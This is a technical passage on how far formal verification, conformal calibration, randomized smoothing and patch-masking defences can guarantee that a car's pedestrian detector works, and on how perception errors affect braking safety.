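A detector for a real car is much larger. SMIRK's YOLOv5s has 7.5 million parameters, and at that model's usual input size of 640 by 640 pixels, an image has 1.2 million colour values, about 150 times as many as in the benchmark. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 show:

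| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

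The largest network was the easiest to verify. Some of its properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons' values almost unchanged. The smallest networks are transformers, which multiply varying quantities together and are harder to bound between straight lines. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks also removed the questions that CROWN could answer easily, which left harder ones.

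Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. In the example at the start, the first ReLU is always on. Replacing it with 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) leaves every output unchanged but swaps one predictable ReLU for two that may be on or off. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites existing networks in a similar way to make them harder.

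A full-size pedestrian detector is hard to verify because of the combination of many changing pixels, many layers and many ReLUs that could switch. The competition's results don't show how much α,β-CROWN could prove about one, even for pixel balls as small as the benchmark's.

### Rounding

Rounding can make a property proved in exact arithmetic fail when the program runs. If the small network receives x = 100,000,000, the exact value of y is 1. But numbers near 100 million are 8 apart in the common 32-bit format, so a computer adds 1 to x, rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, subtracts x and returns 0. A proof that y equals 1 for every positive x would be correct in exact arithmetic, but the property would not hold for the program.

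Image values never get that large, and the numbers inside an ordinary detector rarely do, but a network's designer can put large numbers inside it on purpose. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built such networks for *No Soundness in the Real World*. The networks detect features of the machine they run on, such as the precision of its arithmetic or the order in which it adds numbers, and change their output accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tested was vulnerable to these networks, which could behave well in the laboratory but badly in the car.

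In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard distinguish between an attacker who can choose only the network's inputs and one who can also choose its weights and design. The first must look for images at the very edge of what a verifier can prove, where a tiny rounding error reverses the verdict. The second matters to a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no safety guarantee against either attacker.

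Without an attacker, rounding matters mainly when a score is very close to its threshold. The obvious remedy is to prove a margin, for example that a score stays above 0.458 when the software needs 0.448, and to show that rounding error cannot exceed that margin. When a neuron adds 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. If that sum is 50, the error is at most about 0.003. Typical errors are far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the maximum error at every neuron and track its effect through every layer.

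PyRAT deals with part of this problem. Its developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, which means that rounding inside the verifier cannot make its bounds too narrow. They do not claim this for graphics processors, and PyRAT's 2026 entry ran on a machine that had one. Szász and colleagues make the more basic objection that bounds enclosing a network's exact output may still not enclose the output of the program in the car, because that program makes its own rounding errors. Covering those errors too, they argue, takes much more computation.

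Rounding also affected the competition's counterexamples. According to Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, some violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a small tolerance.

A new competition rule for 2026 requires a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted set of inputs, because a tolerance there would enlarge the set and change the question. A judge's computer then runs the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and overturns any rival "proof". If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the rival proof stands. With a required score of 0.448, an image that scores 0.44805 would be such a near miss, and both tools would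 earn points for contradictory answers. This is reasonable for a competition, but a carmaker still wouldn't know whether the chip in the car will keep the box. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no single reference computer can settle such borderline cases for all others.

### Mistakes in the verifier

Like other programs, verifiers can have bugs. In 2026 the judges counted 1,135 wrong answers on the main benchmarks, most of them harmless for safety. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of the wrong answers, which its author attributes largely to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. Anyone can detect a garbled counterexample by running the network on it.

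The judges usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench addresses this with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false, yet NeuralSAT claimed to prove 12 of them and CORA 18. These false proofs earned points in the ranking without tolerance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses properties that are true by construction.

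The 2026 transformer benchmark illustrates how hard it is to check a verifier's results without known answers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have an excellent method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The possibility of a bug is at least worth checking, because ACT proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127.

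The verifier nnenum gave no wrong answers in 2025 but gave 58 in 2026. Its team had changed how it handles some layers, and the organisers had changed their rules for counterexamples, so either change could be the cause. A safety engineer who relies on a verifier would have to evaluate each new version.

One test that takes little compute is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier calculated for it. If a verifier calculated an upper bound of 0.5 for ReLU(x) in the small network, running the network at x = 0.8 would expose the error. ACT includes such a check, which catches only errors that the samples reveal. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) has the more ambitious aim of verifying the verification method itself.

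Proof certificates remove the need to trust the verifier, because the verifier outputs a proof that a much smaller program checks. For the CROWN proof above, the checker would confirm that x + 1 is never negative, that the line (x + 1)/2 is at least as high as ReLU(x) at both ends of the range, and that x + 1 minus the line is never negative. Checking the line at the two ends is enough because the ReLU curve bends upwards. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier's search no longer matters.

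A branch-and-bound certificate needs an argument of this sort for every case, along with evidence that the cases cover the whole input set, so it grows with the number of cases. The competition does not yet require certificates, though its organisers named them as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. A certificate applies to the network as written in a file, computed with exact arithmetic unless the statement to be proved includes rounding.

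### From the verified network to the program in the car

Engineers often quantize a network before installing it, which means storing its weights as small integers to save memory and time. With steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.54. Each weight moves by at most 0.005, but a neuron's sum over 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 could shift by as much as 5, over a thousand times the limit for 32-bit rounding calculated above. In practice most of these errors cancel and quantized detectors can work well, but the proof for the original network does not apply to the quantized one.

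Jia and Rinard point out that verifying the quantized network directly avoids the problem with floating-point numbers, because integer arithmetic is exact. However, rounding to integers turns smooth functions into step functions, which are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. The traffic-sign networks in the table are an extreme example, with weights of only +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of their 45 properties. But α,β-CROWN showed that 36 of those properties were false, so the result is only weak evidence about how hard 8-bit detectors are to verify.

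A different approach is to prove the property for every network whose weights lie within a certain distance of the original, including the quantized version. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of NNV can handle varying weights. The distance has to be large enough to cover the rounding of every weight at once, which loosens the bounds. The proof must account separately for any rounding of the values passed between layers.

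Image preprocessing comes before the network and can undo a guarantee without touching a single weight. The camera's software typically corrects the exposure, sharpens the image and scales it down, while the verifier's pixel ball usually describes the finished image. Scaling by averaging is harmless, because if no camera pixel changes by more than one step, no average does either. Sharpening is different. A common filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours. If the pixel rises by one step and the neighbours fall by one, the result changes by

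5 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 9 steps.

If sharpening amplifies sensor noise, a proof that covers one-step changes in the finished image would not cover one step of noise at the sensor. Averaging and sharpening are simple sums, so engineers can add them to the front of the network and verify everything together. Automatic exposure is harder to include because the brightness of each pixel depends on the rest of the scene.

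The program in the car must also prepare images the same way as the program in the laboratory. Two software libraries can scale the same photograph slightly differently, and a basic mistake such as swapping the red and blue channels gives the network images far outside any pixel ball. Ordinary testing that compares the two programs' outputs on a large set of recorded images would catch the swapped channels at once.

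Retraining replaces the verified network altogether. Suppose an update changes the small network to

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 1.1 × ReLU(x).

Before the update, y was at least 0.95 for every x from 0 to 1. Now y falls to 0.9 at x = 1, so the old proof no longer holds for that half of the range. The verifier can still reuse much of the work behind it. The split at x = 0 is still correct, and nothing has changed on the left, where the second ReLU is off. On the right, the verifier only has to recalculate one formula, y = 1 − 0.1x.

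Incremental re-verification applies this idea to large networks. The verifier keeps the cases from the old proof, recalculates the bounds in each and splits further only where they now fail. This should save the most time when the weights have changed only slightly. After training from scratch, the old cases probably won't help, since different ReLUs will be uncertain. At the competition's five minutes per image, checking a library of 10,000 photographs without reusing old proofs could take one machine up to 35 days after every update.

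## Guarantees from calibration, smoothing and masking

An exhaustive proof is impractical for a full-size YOLO because even basic bounds could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*). But engineers can also derive guarantees from a detector's outputs alone. These guarantees work for detectors of any size and can cover thresholding and non-max suppression. Most are probabilistic, and all assume something about where the images come from or how they can change.

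### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to calculate a safety margin for its future boxes. It needs a calibration set of labelled pedestrians not used in training. For each pedestrian, engineers calculate how many pixels they would have to add to every side of the predicted box for it to contain the labelled box. If the predicted box's left edge is 3 pixels inside the labelled box, its top edge is 5 pixels inside and its other two edges are already outside, the pedestrian needs a margin of 5 pixels.

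Suppose there are 999 calibration pedestrians and the permitted error level is 5%. The engineers sort the 999 margins and enlarge every future box by the 950th smallest. If nothing distinguishes a new pedestrian from the others, the new margin is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The enlarged box contains the new label if that margin is among the 950 smallest, so the probability is 950/1,000, or 95%. With n calibration pedestrians and an error level α, the engineers use the margin ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

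This argument works for detectors of any quality, but a poor detector needs larger boxes to get the same guarantee. A margin of 9 pixels on each side turns a 40 by 100 box into one of 58 by 118, and quadruples the area of a distant pedestrian's 12 by 30 box. Engineers can reduce that effect by making the margin proportional to the box's width and height.

If the detector returns no box for a pedestrian, the required margin is infinite. If it misses 50 or more of the 999 pedestrians, the 950th smallest margin is also infinite. The score threshold therefore has to be calibrated along with the margin.

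### Confidence, location and class

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the threshold first and then the boxes and classes. They give each image a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of its labelled objects that the boxes fail to cover. For a single setting λ, where a larger λ means a larger correction, the basic method chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

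(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 represents the new image, whose loss is assumed to be as bad as possible. The expected loss on a new image is then at most α.

For a detector, the procedure has three parts:

1. Confidence: lower the score threshold until the detector returns enough boxes. The strictest loss counts an image as a failure if it has fewer boxes than labelled objects.
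2. Location: enlarge the boxes until the location loss is below its limit.
3. Class: replace each box's single class with a set of likely classes, and enlarge the set until it contains the true class often enough.

The method calibrates all three parts on the same images, which could bias the later parts. To prevent this, it calculates two thresholds. The car uses the lower one, which lets through more boxes, while the engineers use the higher one to calibrate the margins and class sets. The corrections therefore come from slightly harder conditions than those in the car.

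Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. They used 2,500 images for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. The table shows their best results for DETR, a transformer-based detector.

| Requirement | Permitted error | Measured error | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many boxes as objects | 2% | 1.9% | 26.4 boxes per image |
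| Boxes cover whole objects | 5% | 4.9% | Sides 58% longer |
| Boxes cover the objects' area | 5% | 5.1% | Sides 6% longer |
| Class set contains the true class | 5% | 5.1% | 1.04 classes per box |

The errors are close to their limits, as they should be, but the rows come from different settings. Calibration has to pair each labelled object with a predicted box, and the results depend heavily on how this is done. Pairing by position lengthened the boxes' sides by only 6%, but the class sets averaged 44 classes. Pairing by class cut that average to 1.04 but made the sides 15 times as long. A compromise lengthened the sides by 40% and gave an average of 8.7 classes. For emergency braking, a tight box with an uncertain class is probably more useful than the reverse.

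The guarantee also doesn't limit false positives. Andéol and colleagues explain that their method generally fails to control precision, the share of boxes that match a real object, because precision doesn't always move in one direction as the settings change.

Averaging over images causes another problem for driving, because an image with no objects has a loss of zero. If nine out of ten images show an empty road, an average loss of 5% allows an average loss of 50% in the images that show people. Crowds also distort the average. If the detector finds everyone in 100 images of one person each but misses half the people in five images of 20 people each, the average loss per image is 2.4%, although the detector has missed a quarter of the people. Calibrating on individual pedestrians avoids both effects.

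Bao, Min and colleagues calibrate on individual objects in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (September 2026). They sort a detector's boxes by confidence and ask how many the software must keep so that at least one has the right class and covers at least 60% of a given object. For each calibration object, they find the least cautious cut-off that allows only lists containing such a box. They then choose the final cut-off from these values using the same ranking rule as for the margins.

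Their experiment used the small detector YOLOv11n and 3,205 COCO images of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic-related objects. With a permitted error of 10%, the software kept an average of 12.4 boxes per image, which covered 90.0% of objects. An older kind of calibration, which bounds the error of all possible lists at once, covered 95.2% but kept 82.8 boxes per image. A version of the new method that adapts to each image reduced the median from 6.2 boxes to 3.3 but raised the average to 17.3.

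This is a large improvement in efficiency, but the kept boxes still covered about 38% of the image on average, which would leave a planner little free road. The 90% is also for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic objects together, so coverage of pedestrians alone could be higher or lower.

### Whom an average can hide

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration pedestrians and the new one would be just as likely to appear in any other order. Random draws from a single source meet this condition, but pedestrians photographed in July and those a car meets in January do not, because in January coats are thicker and it gets dark earlier. Bao and colleagues' objects meet it only approximately, because objects in the same photograph share its light and weather. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that they calibrated on COCO's validation images, which may not be independent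 of how the detectors were trained and selected.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over everyone. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are adults in daylight and the detector fails on 2% of them. It can then fail on 32% of everyone else:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

The remaining 10% could be children, people in dark clothing and people out at night. In the earlier example, 49 of the 999 calibration pedestrians needed a larger margin than the one chosen, and all 49 could have been photographed after dark without changing the calculation.

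Andéol and colleagues point out that the ideal, a guarantee for each individual image, is impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can get separate guarantees for groups by calibrating each group on its own. At a 5% error level, each group needs at least 19 pedestrians, because with 19 the method already uses the largest of their margins. However, the 95% success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 pedestrians, about one calibration set in 20 gives a true success rate below 85%. With 999, the true rate usually stays within 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

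The software also has to select the right group's margin. A light sensor can distinguish night from day, but the software cannot choose the margin for children until it has detected a child. Engineers could instead apply the largest margin of any group to everyone. This protects every listed group but causes more needless braking, and it gives no separate guarantee for unlisted groups, such as people carrying ladders.

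### No misses in N trials

An error level of 5% is far too high for the final safety target of a vehicle, and much lower levels need much more data. Suppose a detector finds all N pedestrians in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest miss rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

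because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: with no misses in N trials, the miss rate is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. Finding all of 300 pedestrians therefore supports a limit of 1%.

If the target is one miss in a million, the detector must find three million pedestrians without a miss. One miss raises the number needed to about 4.7 million. Even a detector ten times better than the target has only a 74% chance of passing the three-million test. Conformal prediction would need at least 999,999 calibration pedestrians at this error level, and the margin would then be the largest in that set.

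Checking three million detections is feasible, since one person spending ten seconds on each would finish in about four and a half working years. Finding three million independent pedestrians is harder, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. A person who stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 images from a camera taking ten a second, but those images may count as little more than one trial.

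Testing a detector on rare groups requires many more encounters. If children at night make up one pedestrian in 1,000, showing a miss rate of one in a million for them through ordinary driving would take three billion encounters with pedestrians. Engineers can stage or simulate encounters with children at night, but the limit on the miss rate then applies to staged or simulated children. Retraining the detector also restarts the count. If developers use missed pedestrians to improve the detector, they can no longer use the same people as independent evidence that it works.

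### Random noise around one photograph

This kind of sampling is much easier around one image than on the road, because perturbed copies of a photograph take almost no computation to make. Liu and colleagues use it to verify unmodified YOLO detectors, including non-max suppression. They draw random images from a pixel ball with an ε of 1/255 or 2/255, and calculate an upper bound on how many of these images could make a labelled object disappear from the detector's output.

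The method runs the detector on 30,000 random images and records the largest change in each output value, which sets a range for that value. It then uses another 5,000 images to find a single factor for widening all the ranges. Because the method has only one number left to estimate, 5,000 images are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the widened ranges contain the outputs for at least 99% of images in the ball.

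A solver then checks non-max suppression for every combination of outputs in those ranges. It searches for a box that always matches the object and that no badly placed box can delete. This takes 4.9 seconds per object on average. If the solver finds a combination that would make the object disappear, the method uses 2,000 more random images to estimate whether the detector could come close to producing it. The method then excludes a region of outputs that the detector is unlikely to reach and repeats the check. In total, it uses 37,000 images per object and guarantees, with 98% confidence, that the object disappears in at most 2% of the ball's images.

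Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 COCO photographs containing 527 labelled objects. For YOLO11x with an ε of 1/255, they classed 390 objects as robust after separate tests on a million random images per object. The method certified 94.9% of these, along with 2.9% of the other 137. With an ε of 2/255, it certified 85.2% of the robust objects. The researchers didn't use larger values of ε because the detectors became so fragile that a few samples were enough to find failures.

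The reasoning behind the rule of three gives the same 98% guarantee with far fewer images. If a detector finds the object in all of 194 random images, its failure rate is at most 2% with 98% confidence, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 0.02. This test covers non-max suppression because the whole detector runs on every image. If the detector found the object in all 37,000 images, the limit would be about 0.01%. Liu and colleagues compare their method with sampling methods that estimate many quantities at once, one of which would need over 11 million images. Their method's output ranges have other uses, such as checking for boxes around nothing, but the main guarantee doesn't require them.

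Both tests assume random noise, which is much milder than a deliberate attack. If each of the 1,228,800 colour values in a 640 by 640 image moves one step up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and their sum is typically about 1,100 steps. An attacker can choose each direction to reduce a neuron's output, so that all 1,228,800 steps add up. A detector can therefore easily pass the random test and still fail on an image that an attacker picks from the same ball.

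### Smoothing the detector

Randomized smoothing alters the detector to protect against the worst small change to an image. It was first used on classifiers. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the original image barely affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

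Boxes cannot be combined by majority vote, and one wildly misplaced box can distort an average. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore take the median of each box coordinate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the largest permitted change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. The median for any permitted image then lies between two percentiles of the noisy results for the original:

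Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Their experiment used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so the two percentiles are Φ(−1.44) = 7.5% and Φ(1.44) = 92.5%. If 7.5% of the noisy copies put a box's left edge at or below pixel 296 and 92.5% put it at or below pixel 304, no permitted change can move the smoothed box's left edge outside that range. The ranges for all four edges give a worst-case IoU, again by checking 16 boxes.

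The number and order of boxes vary from copy to copy, so the software has to match them before taking medians. It groups boxes by class and by region of the image, then sorts each group by position. A separate network removes much of the noise before the detector runs.

Chiang and colleagues smoothed YOLOv3 using 2,000 noisy copies of each COCO image. Without any attack, smoothing lowered average precision, a score that falls with both missed objects and false boxes, from 48.7% to about 32%. The certified average precision, the guaranteed minimum under any permitted attack, was only 4.2%. The true robustness is probably better, because the one attack they tried reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%.

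Even this weak guarantee covers only very small changes. In a 640 by 640 image, an ε of 0.36 allows every colour value to move by about a twelfth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, or a single value to move by 92 steps. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the original YOLOv3. To process ten camera images a second, a car using the smoothed detector would have to run YOLOv3 20,000 times a second.

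### Patches that hide people

Bounded pixel changes and random noise don't describe a printed patch. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed patches fooled person detectors and specially designed clothing hid its wearer from several of them.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against one patch of unknown shape, size, position and content. It splits the image in two along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and blanks out each side in turn, which produces 120 masked copies. It then runs an ordinary detector on the copies and the original.

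If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked copies contains none of the patch's pixels. That copy is the same as it would be without the attack, so the detector returns the same boxes. For a patch on someone's chest, a line just below the patch could leave the legs visible. If the detector finds those legs in the masked copy of a clean photograph, it will also find them when the person wears the patch, whatever is printed on it. To certify a pedestrian, the researchers repeat this check for every position the patch could take.

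The software must then remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker remove the useful one. It deletes a box from a masked copy only if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. The larger box may come from the attacker, but it still has to overlap the person. Suppose a masked copy gives a 40 by 40 box around the legs, entirely inside the 40 by 100 label. Some final box must then cover more than

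(0.6 × 1,600) / 4,000 = 24%

of the label. This falls far short of containment, but it could be enough to show an emergency-braking system that something is in the lane.

The published results use an even weaker standard, which accepts any overlap with the object if the class is right. The table shows the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues certified with the YOLOR detector against a square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC is an older collection of photographs with 20 object classes.

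| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Over the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The researchers set the detector's thresholds so that it found 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects when not under attack. The defence lowered average precision on VOC only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%. They estimate that, with eight graphics processors and other improvements, it could process 25 VOC images a second, which would make it much more practical than smoothing.

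A patch on a pedestrian's coat belongs in the weakest row, and the problem gets worse with distance. In a 640 by 640 image, a 1% patch measures 64 by 64 pixels, so it can cover 64% of a 40 by 100 pedestrian and all of a 12 by 30 one. No defence can recover a completely covered person, though a patch printed on a coat would appear smaller as its wearer gets farther away. Clothing covered in the attack pattern is a greater problem, because any mask that removes the pattern also removes most of the person.

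The assumption of a single patch also fails when two people wear patches. Xiang and colleagues tried pairs of masks against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, they certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object but only 5.1% when they were over it. Their guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, so a patch could still create a false pedestrian and make the car brake.

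The certificates also start from clean, labelled photographs, while a car may first see a person who is already wearing a patch. *MRCert* (2026) uses masks to provide certified recovery for images that already contain a patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed by choosing masks that are guaranteed to cover the patch, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies that a system will flag harmful patched versions of an image, even for some images that the classifier gets wrong without a patch. In a car, such a warning would show that the camera system's output may be unreliable, but it wouldn't locate the pedestrian, so the car would have to slow down or rely on another sensor.

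## From correct detections to avoided collisions

Verifying a detector's bounding boxes helps protect a pedestrian only if the car uses those boxes to brake in time. The detector's output usually goes to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, and then to a controller, which decides when to slow down. Whether the car brakes in time also depends on how the detector's errors are spread over successive frames.

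### Misses that come together

Misses in neighbouring frames often share a cause, and this can change the risk enormously. With the 7% miss rate that SMIRK's requirements allow, the chance of five misses in a row in independent frames would be

0.07⁵ = 0.0000017,

or fewer than two in a million. If the detector instead misses the same 7% of people in every frame, the chance is 7%. A test on unrelated photographs cannot distinguish these cases, because the average miss rate is the same in both.

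Real detectors probably lie in between. If a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next 80% of the time, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.07 × 0.8⁴, or 2.9%, about 17,000 times the figure for independent frames. The dependence varies with the cause of the error. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, treats location errors due to rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car, because the surface is still there in the next frame.

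Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works backwards from a safety target to a miss rate. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. It takes 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails after seven misses. The target is to fail at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. With independent images, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would just meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives

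P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005, summed over k from 7 to 12.

Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent, but argues that engineers may still assume independence to set the requirement, provided they don't assume it when checking whether the system meets the target. A network can satisfy the 10% requirement while the system falls far short of its target. If the network misses one sign in ten in every frame and always detects the others, the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. The worst pattern is exactly seven misses in some encounters and none in the rest, which would raise the failure rate to 12 × 0.1 / 7, or 17%. Engineers therefore have to test whether the system meets its target on real image sequences, even when the network meets its own requirement.

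A tracker covers short gaps in detection by keeping an object on record when the detector misses it. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten images a second, nine misses last 0.9 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s to move 1.35 metres from where they were last detected.

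### Proving the controller safe for every permitted error

A perception contract is a stated limit on how far the detector's estimates may differ from the truth. Engineers prove that the car is safe for every error within the limit, and separately gather evidence that the detector stays within it.

Imagine a person standing in the road ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The contract lets the estimated distance exceed the true distance by at most 10%, and allows at most three missed frames in a row. The car needs 21 metres to stop and travels up to 5.6 metres between one estimate and the next. The controller brakes at the first estimate of D metres or less. The previous estimate was above D, so the true distance at that moment was above D/1.1. The car stops in time if

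D/1.1 − 5.6 ≥ 21, which gives D ≥ 29.3 metres.

A controller that brakes at 30 metres is therefore safe for every permitted combination of errors, as long as the person was already visible from farther away. The proof doesn't involve pixels, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct such limits for a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that follows rows of crops. Their method has four steps:

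1. Run the perception network in a simulator that knows the vehicle's true position, and record the network's estimates.
2. Fit simple linear formulas that predict the average estimate for each true position.
3. Around each average, calculate the largest set of estimates that the controller can receive without steering the vehicle into danger.
4. Use a program-analysis tool to check that the vehicle is safe whenever its estimates stay in these sets.

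The researchers then measured how often the real network's estimates fell inside the sets. Under some conditions more than 90% did, but in parts of the vehicle's range the match was poor. The proof does not cover estimates outside the sets. An occasional one may not cause a crash, but the proof cannot be used to rule that out.

According to Mitra and colleagues, neural network verification tools cannot prove a perception contract, because the contract compares the network's output with the true state of the world, which is not one of the network's inputs. The evidence has to come from data. The calibration methods described earlier can supply an error bound, but it holds only with the stated probability and only in conditions similar to those in the calibration data.

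The same survey describes how researchers have used contracts to work out an ODD. They start with a wide range of conditions, derive a contract and check the system's safety. If the check fails, they narrow the range and try again. For automated aircraft landing, this produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the system was safe.

Contracts suit quantities that a camera system always estimates, such as an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway. They fit pedestrian detection less well because a missed person produces no estimate. The contract in the example therefore needed a separate limit on consecutive misses. The evidence for that limit is likely to be the weakest because long runs of misses, which are dangerous on the road, are rare in test data.

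### From a table of errors to a chance of stopping

If a firm limit on errors is unrealistic, engineers can use probabilities instead. A confusion matrix records how often a detector reports each class when each class is truly present. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) converts this matrix into a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state combines the car's position and speed. The detector's report determines what the controller does next, so the probability of each report becomes the probability of moving to the state that follows.

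A small version needs only five states. A car approaches an occupied crossing at 2 cells per step, with three cells left. At each step, the detector reports the pedestrian with probability 2/3, a figure from one of Badithela and colleagues' illustrative matrices. If the pedestrian is reported, the car slows by 1 cell per step before moving; otherwise it keeps its speed. Once stopped, it stays stopped.

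| Cells left | Speed | If the detector reports the pedestrian | If it doesn't | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stops | Enters the crossing | 2/3 = 66.7% |
| 1 | 1 | Stops | 0 left, speed 1 | 8/9 = 88.9% |
| 2 | 1 | Stops | 1 left, speed 1 | 26/27 = 96.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 left, speed 1 | Enters the crossing | 4/9 = 44.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 left, speed 1 | 1 left, speed 2 | 64/81 = 79.0% |

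Each row uses the results above it. From the starting state in the last row, the chance is 2/3 × 26/27 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 64/81. If the detector finds the pedestrian 93% of the time, the same calculation gives 99.0%.

These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. If it instead always detects 93% of pedestrians and never detects the other 7%, the car fails to stop for that 7%. This is seven times the failure rate the chain predicts, although the confusion matrix is the same.

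In Badithela and colleagues' own example, the road has 65 cells and the car must stop at cell 56. It slows if the detector reports a pedestrian or another object, and speeds up if it reports nothing. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough room, so it must slow at every step. Its chance of stopping in the right place is

(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) = 0.089,

where 12/15 is the chance that the detector reports either a pedestrian or an object. The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a slipped decimal point. Mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm until the last step, because the car slows for both. The researchers also found that tuning the detector to miss fewer pedestrians made the car stop more often for nothing, so no setting was best for every requirement.

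A chapter of Badithela's thesis, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeats the analysis with a lidar detector and the nuScenes driving data. The detector correctly classified 63% of the labelled pedestrians, ranging from 66% at 11–20 metres to 60% at 31–40 metres. The resulting probabilities of stopping correctly were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that, according to the chapter, safety engineers usually expect. The chapter attributes the shortfall partly to using a single sensor without tracking.

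The result also depended on what counted as a correct report. A planner that has to stop for a group doesn't need an exact count of the people in it, so the chapter includes a calculation that treats a report as correct if the detector finds anyone at roughly the right distance. This raises the calculated safety, but it also accepts reports in which the detector finds a bystander and misses the person on the crossing. Dividing each distance band into patches about the width of a car gave results in between.

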